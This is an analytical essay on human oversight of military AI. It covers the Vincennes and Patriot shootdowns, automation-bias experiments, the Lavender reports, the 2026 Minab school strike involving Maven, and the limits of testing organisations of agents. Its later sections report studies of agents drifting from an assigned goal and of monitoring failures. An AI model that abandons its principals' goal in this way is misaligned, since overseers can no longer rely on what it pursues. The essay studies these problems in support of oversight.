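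The F-14 label was also a human error. An operator saw a transponder code that Iranian F-14s used, but Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner. The signal may have come from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the range setting did not follow the target automatically. Navy doctors who advised the investigators thought one crew member then unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack everyone expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement went on.

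Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. The investigators concluded that he might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings.

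Crowe's review of the investigation states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. This contradicts *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The system had the right altitude, but to see that the aircraft was climbing, somebody had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

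### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake. In 2003 the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. In the later F-18 case, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for the ballistic missile that the system had wrongly reported, then found the jet and hit it. The standby procedure was supposed to allow a second look, but it gave nobody a new source of information about the track. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the two shootdowns killed three people.

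Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it used less experienced crews, trained them less and taught them to trust the system without question. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

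### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at staying vigilant when nothing happens, and that practice during the quiet hours does little if the software is doing the work. Operators get better at classifying aircraft by doing it all day, but their skill declines if they only watch software do it. They then have to take over in the cases the software cannot handle, without having followed what led up to them.

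Making a system more accurate reduces the number of errors but may also reduce the share that people catch. Suppose a system misclassifies one track in 500 and an operator sees ten tracks a shift. The operator will meet an error about once in 50 shifts and will learn from the other 49 that checking is a waste of effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

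Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground", where automation still depends on people to correct its failures but leaves them poorly prepared to do so. He accepts that defence against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, and does not conclude that a person should approve everything.

Organisations of agents are likely to be harder to monitor than a Patriot battery. Richard and colleagues note that when agents delegate to one another, a failure reaches the commander's picture of the battle sooner, leaving less time to intervene. They warn against treating an operator's presence as proof of oversight, and leave whether people can supervise such systems to future studies with human subjects.

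*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. On the Vincennes, the altitude error was detectable from the ship's own data, but the people who might have spotted it were short of time and expected an attack. At the airfield, the officer could abort an interceptor heading for a light aircraft, but only after discovering what the target was.

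### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on how readily they defer to AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

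People who were least familiar with AI changed their answers 19% of the time when given AI advice. The rate was highest among people with moderate familiarity, at 29%, and was 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But these figures are not error rates, because changing an answer was right when the advice was correct.

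Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the picture always contained enough information to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

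The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The study analyses 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer the cadet had already given, so there was nothing to change.

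People deferred far more to the robot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

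| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than chance in those cases, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model real military procedure, and the participants were students and members of the public.

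The two designs differ in many ways, but I suspect the important difference is what people could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55%. It is reasonable for people to defer to a second opinion when their own is barely better than a guess, unless the second opinion is worthless. An officer who sees only the word "hostile" on a screen is much closer to the drone participants than to the cadets. Turning the tower camera on the slow object would give the officer something to check, as the cadets had.

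Advice can also change people's moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48% changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 93% of those who had changed their answer changed it again.

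The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, so a human adviser would not necessarily have made the cadets' judgement more independent. The experiment had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Still, the software's wording may influence an officer who is supposed to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

Most tests with language-model agents so far have been civilian. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. An orchestrator would make this kind of error if it shortened "probably a drone, poor signal" to "drone".

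*READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An average across many tasks counts a rejected good recommendation as a mistake like any other, so this finding is not enough to justify removing the reviewer when the software is better. A human who reviews attacks may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls, as long as the extra mistakes are mostly refusals to fire.

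### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed claims about human review in war concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender helps to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. By their account, a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

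The Israeli army denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the army. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. But both explanations could be true. Accepting a lower confidence level produces a longer list with more mistakes for reviewers to catch. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and the denial rests on the army's word. Time-stamped review records could settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

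If the officers' account is right, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target was a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would not catch a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant, even if the check took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

### How much time a reviewer has

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The worry is understandable given the pace of the Iran campaign, which included the strike on a school in Minab. But even at the first day's average of one target every 86 seconds, each of 20 teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. If half the targets arrived within three hours, each team would have about seven minutes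 per target during those hours. Either is enough time to look at the original images, if the teams have access to them and no other work.

The value of a human check depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the errors lets four through, while one that catches 30% lets 14 through. Both catch rates are assumptions, since nobody has published one for reviewers of Maven or any similar system in combat. A force can also improve the software, and cutting its errors to ten would help as much as a check that catches half of the original 20.

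Reviewers also reject sound targets. If a check that catches 80% of mistakes wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 sound targets, it stops 16 wrong attacks and 49 legitimate ones. The check then does more good than harm if a wrong attack is more than about three times as bad as a missed target. Most people would accept that ratio for a strike on a house, but it is much less clear for an incoming missile, because failing to shoot it down could also kill civilians.

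For a person who supervises several drones, robotics researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs attention. If a drone can work alone for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to eight others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is nine. If the operator also has to wait 30 seconds each time for video to arrive, the interaction takes 60 seconds and the fan-out drops to five.

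Both numbers are upper limits. With nine drones the operator is busy every second, and the formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If three need a decision at once, the third waits a minute. The limit also depends on the task. Redirecting a drone may take 30 seconds, but if checking a target properly takes three minutes, the fan-out is only 2.3. One person might therefore be able to redirect nine drones but approve attacks for only two.

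An orchestrator can raise these numbers by handling routine requests itself, but then someone has to decide which requests are routine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) therefore treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating human attention, whereas older systems mainly required a way to give commands.

### What might make the check better

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but training may not have caused them. They could also reflect West Point's selection of students or the timing of the tests, since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. After the researchers controlled for group, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introductory course could backfire if it took people from ignorance to overconfidence.

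Patriot offers a more direct test. After 2003 the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong, had them practise incidents like the shootdowns, and showed them how to question a classification. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Training time had not grown much, and soldiers still moved on before they became fully proficient. He wants crews to practise hard cases for longer, but this is expensive and difficult when the software changes every month.

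**Showing uncertainty.** Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. People with the right preparation therefore seem to use information about reliability, but here the information was useless because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A confidence score would have the same problem if engineers had measured it in clear weather and the officer relied on it in snow.

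A clearer display may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An officer using such a display might approve the same wrong target, only more confidently.

Links to the original evidence look more promising. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that pointed reviewers of debt-collection cases to the relevant passages in the documents. Accuracy rose by 6%, review time fell by more than 25%, and reviewers made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed. Checking a label against the original drone video is the same sort of task, but I expect a smaller gain in targeting because the video may not show who is inside a lorry, whereas a debt file usually contains the answer.

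**A second reviewer.** None of these experiments tested one, but the potential gain is easy to calculate. With 20 wrong nominations and two reviewers who err independently, either of whom can block an attack, the expected number of errors that remain would be:

| Share of errors each reviewer catches | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 14 | 9.8 |

The calculation fails if the reviewers share a source or influence each other. Four people on the Vincennes believed that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. Crew on the nearby frigate USS Sides made a better assessment. Two of them judged the aircraft to be an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat to his ship. He turned his attention elsewhere, and the Vincennes fired. A second review is therefore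 of little use unless a disagreement stops the attack until somebody resolves it.

Making people think before they see the software's answer reduced overtrust in a study about planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite that study and suggest trying the same delay for decisions about force, but their own results are a reason for caution. Their participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its own, yet most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A delay helps if the reviewer uses it to get new information, such as a second camera angle, but there may be no time for that when a missile is 40 seconds away.

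### Field data that would settle the question

Laboratory studies cannot show how often an officer at Central Command catches a bad nomination during a night shift. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes a report after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed. These reports would be useful, but they need to include more than how often people overrode the software.

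Suppose two headquarters each review 1,000 targets nominated by software and reject 20. At the first, the software made 20 errors and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, it made 100 and the reviewers caught 20. The override rate is 2% at both, yet the second headquarters approved 80 wrong attacks. To distinguish the two cases, a force would have to record the software's recommendation, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time spent and the decision, and then find out what each target was. For a random sample, reviewers should also give their own verdict before they see the software's, so that analysts can tell whether reviewers and software make the same mistakes.

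*READY or Not* proposes that organisations measure how often human review succeeds, or openly state what they assume about it. Measuring this from real errors would be slow. If 2% of target nominations are wrong, a force would need about 5,000 nominations to collect 100 errors, and investigators would have to establish the truth about each target. A force could instead plant about 100 errors and measure the share that reviewers catch to within roughly ten percentage points. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

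To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, an armed force could mix false target nominations into the queue during exercises, including some in which the vehicle is real but the people in it are civilians. It could run the same test in a live headquarters only if engineers ensured that a planted target could never leave the review screen, even if an officer approved it.

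## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces almost certainly fired the missiles. US records still listed the building as a military site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had been a school for years, and none of the reviewers caught the error. Much of the public account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October.

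### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* used satellite images to date the building's separation from the base. A wall stood between them by 2015, new entrances appeared by early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

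In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. These findings come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

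The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Each location in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, or the intelligence staff of US Central Command.

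The New York Times reported that the military's imagery of the site was seven years old. Its age can't be the whole explanation, because an image from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. To notice the change, a reviewer had to compare that image with one from before 2015 or recognize that a play area was unusual for a naval building.

### How the building reached the first day's list

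American planners had kept target lists for decades in case of a war with Iran, and they added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before it began. It is unclear whether the school was an old entry or a new one. The Post's sources differed on what the military thought it was hitting. One said the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, says Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

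Maven then included the site among its recommendations for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account.

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can use computer-vision software to compare images taken at different times. A formal procedure called target vetting is also available for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used either of these checks on the school.

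### The morning of 28 February

The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 local time. Teachers ended classes and phoned parents to collect their children, and many parents say they had half an hour or less before the strike. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. Witnesses quoted by Airwars (2026) put the first missile at 11:16 or 11:20, which fits better with the first reports on social media shortly after 11:30. An injured teacher said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

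The school was probably hit because of a mistake in the choice of target, not because a missile went astray. In an article carried by TribLive, the New York Times analysed satellite images that show precise hits on the school and at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

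Counts of the dead vary, partly because rescuers could not identify about 40% of the bodies at first.

| Who made the count | Date (2026) | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | 28 February | Not given | 51 students |
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | Not given | 149 students |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 or at least 175 | Most or many |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
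| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The later counts are more reliable. The prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 after an investigation, and Airwars identified by name all 157 victims it counted. The UN mission's figures match those of Airwars exactly, so the two counts may share sources.

### What the United States has acknowledged

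President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video of the attack, and the United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks. Within two weeks a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. On 13 March the military said it had elevated the investigation, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported.

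A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The White House dismissed the UN mission's report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

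On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a publication date. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date. The public still did not know who had approved the target, what Maven had displayed about it, or whether anyone had vetted it.

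### Whether AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. They pointed out that the compound was a fixed target of the kind planners select in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. On this account, AI would probably have avoided the error, because a simple internet search could have revealed it.

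In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who listed several failures, including that the record was outdated and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site.

These accounts are compatible on the main points. People created the false record and left it uncorrected. Maven then apparently turned the record into a recommendation, which some staff may have trusted more because it came from the software. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke six months later, so their account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. But both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither includes documents outsiders can check.

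The claim that AI would have avoided the error needs qualifying, because a language model can find a school's website only if somebody has set it to search for one. Maven and the Claude model were already in use that morning, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended the school as a target.

US forces have also made comparable mistakes where AI had no known role. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 2021, US forces misidentified ten civilians in Afghanistan, seven of them children, and killed them in a strike.

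Maven may have affected the timing, however. The school closed because the war had begun, so a strike one day later would probably have hit an empty building. If Maven's ranking put the site on the first day's list, it could have caused many deaths, even though people supplied the false label. But planners might have chosen the same day without software, since US forces also attacked the base next door.

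### Who or what could have caught the error

The earliest chance to correct the error would have come from linking the system that held the 2019 note to the one that held the building's target record. Reviewers would then have had almost seven years to act on the note, though someone would still have had to read it, confirm that the building was a school and change the record. Staff had already reviewed the site several times without correcting the record, so the link would have helped a lot but might not have been enough.

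In the last two days before the war, a careful reviewer could have caught the error, perhaps within a few minutes, with a current satellite image, an older one and a search engine. But Albergotti notes that a reviewer who saw only recent images and the old label had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The reviewer needed something to check the label against, as the West Point cadets had with their aircraft guide.

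An agent could have done the same search for every target on the list, but its instructions would have mattered more than its general ability. If told to look for schools and clinics at each set of coordinates, it would probably have found the school. But an agent that treated the target database as authoritative would have repeated the error with high confidence, because the record didn't indicate any uncertainty.

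The final approval was a weak safeguard for the same reason. Cooper said in March that people always make the final decisions on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision on Minab, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. If that person saw the same false label as everyone else, the approval added no new information.

The strike is also a problem for those who argue that humans should exercise most of their control before the fighting starts. Target lists are one of the main tools for doing so, and an entry on the list used here had been wrong for about a decade.

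### Whether speed removed a check

Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Another source said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for the records. Bloomberg reported that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes. That speed may also have limited vetting, because someone who spent longer on the list might have looked up the site.

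But the error had gone uncorrected through years of peacetime work, when nobody was in a hurry. People using the slower method might also have copied the same false record by hand. At most, speed removed the last good chance to find an existing mistake.

The enemy did not impose that speed either, since the strike on a fixed building could have been delayed a day while someone checked the target. Investigators could establish whether the faster process replaced a check if they have logs of who opened the school's record and for how long, but no such logs are public.

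### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had once employed people to look for this sort of error. After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 ordering the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up teams to work with commanders on target planning. The teams checked that targets were military, helped draw up "no-strike" lists that included schools, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians were nearby.

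Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, according to NPR. A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one person assigned to the work. Commands also had to pay for analysts from their own budgets. ProPublica describes the cuts as part of a wider shift towards "lethality". Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who lost his job in the cuts, later called the strikes "picture perfect" after reviewing the satellite images of Minab.

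Spending 15 minutes checking each of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets would take one person 250 hours, or about three weeks of twelve-hour days. Ten people could finish in just over two days. The staff cuts therefore made a full check much harder, and Bloomberg's sources linked them to the lack of any civilian-harm assessment at Minab.

A full team might still have missed the school. The record was already wrong when the Biden-era teams existed, although they may have had no reason to examine a site that nobody was about to attack. A team would also have had to look beyond the target database to find the school.

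### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

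There is a good case for this remedy, because checking a long list against maps, websites and business registers is tedious for people but takes little computing. It is also much easier than recognising a camouflaged vehicle. The 2024 accuracy figures for Maven, which Air Force Times repeats, concern recognising objects in images, so they are poor evidence of how well software would find a school's website.

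Suppose five of 1,000 listed targets are really civilian sites. Software that flags four of the five, and wrongly flags one in ten of the others, would give reviewers about 104 sites to examine closely. At half an hour each, that is 52 hours of work instead of 500 for the whole list. The flags can only delay or stop attacks, so a false alarm takes time and may mean a missed military opportunity, but it does not add a target.

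The fifth site is the main argument against relying on the software, because it would reach the reviewer without a flag. A reviewer who already trusts Maven too much may take the missing flag as proof that the target is sound. The software could then worsen that excessive trust, which is one of the failures Bloomberg's sources described. A force could reduce this danger by having people also examine a random sample of unflagged targets.

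Public information has gaps too. The Minab school was easy to identify because it had a website. A family living in a disused barracks will not have one, and a clinic may open months before it appears on a map. An enemy could also create a website for a fake school to protect an arms depot. Analysts would have to investigate such claims, but Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

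Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer cancels the strike, someone must also change the original record. Otherwise the warning will stay in a separate system, as the analyst's note did from 2019, and the site may appear on the next target list.

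## Whether an organisation of agents can be tested before it is used

After Minab, someone has to find out whether the revised Maven would detect another false record, and whether the revisions introduced new faults. This is harder with an organisation of agents, because its behaviour can change without anyone editing its code.

All three views on oversight depend on such tests. People who would let machines decide wherever machines do better need to know where that is. People who want an officer to approve every attack need to tell that officer where the software tends to fail, because forty seconds is too short to question everything. People who would rely on limits set before the fighting need good reason to think the software will stay within them. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues quote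 that promise in their August 2026 study of what today's test methods could establish about such a system.

### What ordinary tests assume

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, on testing military AI and autonomous systems. They extracted 240 test practices and worked out what each assumes about the system under test. They found eight such assumptions and seven properties of agents that weaken them. The table pairs each of the first seven assumptions with the property that most directly weakens it.

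| What a test assumes | What happens in an organisation of agents |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise new actions as they pursue a goal |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so variations build up |
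| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Retained memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts behave in combination much as they did alone | Agents delegate to one another in ordinary prose |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Five of the seven properties make this harder |

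One of their examples concerns the first row. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassign a unit" and tests only one may miss the dangerous one.

An assurance case can therefore fail even when its claim is reasonable and its evidence is sound. For example, the claim might be that the airfield's agents identify incoming objects correctly, and the evidence might be a good set of trials in May. The argument connecting them is that the system on duty in August is the same, in the ways that matter, as the one engineers tested. But by August the system has three months of memories, a new data feed and an extra agent, so the trial results may no longer apply to it.

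Richard and colleagues based their account of current practice on public documents, supplemented by about a dozen expert interviews, so they may have missed classified programmes that have closed some of these gaps. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work. They make a good case that the documented methods leave gaps, but they can't show how often agents would fail in practice, for which the available numbers come from civilian experiments.

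### Goals, memories and sources

Commanders want agents to change their priorities when the facts change, but not to change the goal. A tester who sees only the new priorities may be unable to tell whether the agents are responding to new facts or have changed the goal. For example, agents defending an airfield might start ranking the fuel depot above the runway because they received intelligence that the enemy has switched targets, or because they lost track of an order that accepted damage to the depot.

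In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep to a goal in a simulated investment fund. They told each model to maximise profit, then sent it news and messages that pushed it towards cutting emissions instead. The newer models all held to the goal for 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted. But when newer models took over a portfolio and message history from GPT-4o-mini, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

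The newer models date from 2025, and each trading experiment had only ten runs. Still, an armed force would create the same situation whenever it gave a new model an old model's log. Testing the new model with an empty log would not reveal the problem.

Memory can preserve a false conclusion in the same way. At dusk, an agent might infer that slow aircraft from the north belong to a crop-spraying company. The next officer receives this conclusion along with the radar tracks. Richard and colleagues warn that the system may not distinguish what it observed from what it inferred. If the company stopped flying last week, the system could label an armed drone on that route as harmless.

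Older memory tests mostly measured whether a model could recall what it had stored, but recall doesn't help if the stored item is wrong. *STALE* (2026) instead tests whether models notice, without being told explicitly, that a new observation has invalidated an old memory. Even if a model notices, correcting one entry may leave the error in summaries and in other agents' copies.

An agent that picks its own sources can fill gaps quickly, but it also makes experiments hard to interpret. Testers might jam the radar in half their trials to see how jamming affects identification. In those trials, the agent uses the tower camera and a public flight-tracking website instead. If it then makes more mistakes, the cause could be the jamming or the website. Testers can log every query and compare results by source, but this takes many more trials. The agent also determines where its information has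 gaps, so it will not search for missing information if it fails to detect the gap.

### When agents work together

Dividing work among agents can help or hurt, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, with equal computing budgets. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all the tasks, teams performed about the same as single agents.

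The airfield has both parallel and sequential work. Several agents could identify six objects at once, but identifying an object, choosing a response and firing have to happen in order. Good results on the parallel work would therefore be weak evidence of how well the agents would do the sequential work.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. However, this measure did not predict performance once they controlled for other features of the teams.

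Two agents' plans can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous in combination. For example, one agent might plan an interceptor's path through a corridor that another agent has just opened for a returning jet.

Programmers face a similar problem when two agents edit the same code, and there it is easy to measure. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote 155 pairs of tasks that a single set of changes could satisfy. These are their results for the model Claude Opus 4.8:

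| Type of task pair | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Requests call for conflicting edits to the same code | 62% | 16% |
| Requests need a shared interface | 86% | 57% |

In *CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026), which has over 600 tasks, success was on average 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. Telling each agent that the other existed did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but some read messages too late, and some agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

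The designers of these tasks chose them because they were likely to conflict. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) found in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* that the choice of tasks greatly affects the failure rate. The combined result failed in 97% of runs when they deliberately changed code that another agent relied on, but in only one of 834 runs when they used pairs of real tasks from the history of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Human reviewers had already accepted the real changes, and their review may have removed most conflicts, so neither figure shows how often unreviewed plans would conflict.

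Giving an agent an accurate message about the other agent's finished change fixed 82% of the constructed failures. An orchestrator could send such messages, but only if one agent's plan is complete before the other agent starts. Two coalition partners' agents might have no common orchestrator, which would make their position closer to that of the unaware programmers.

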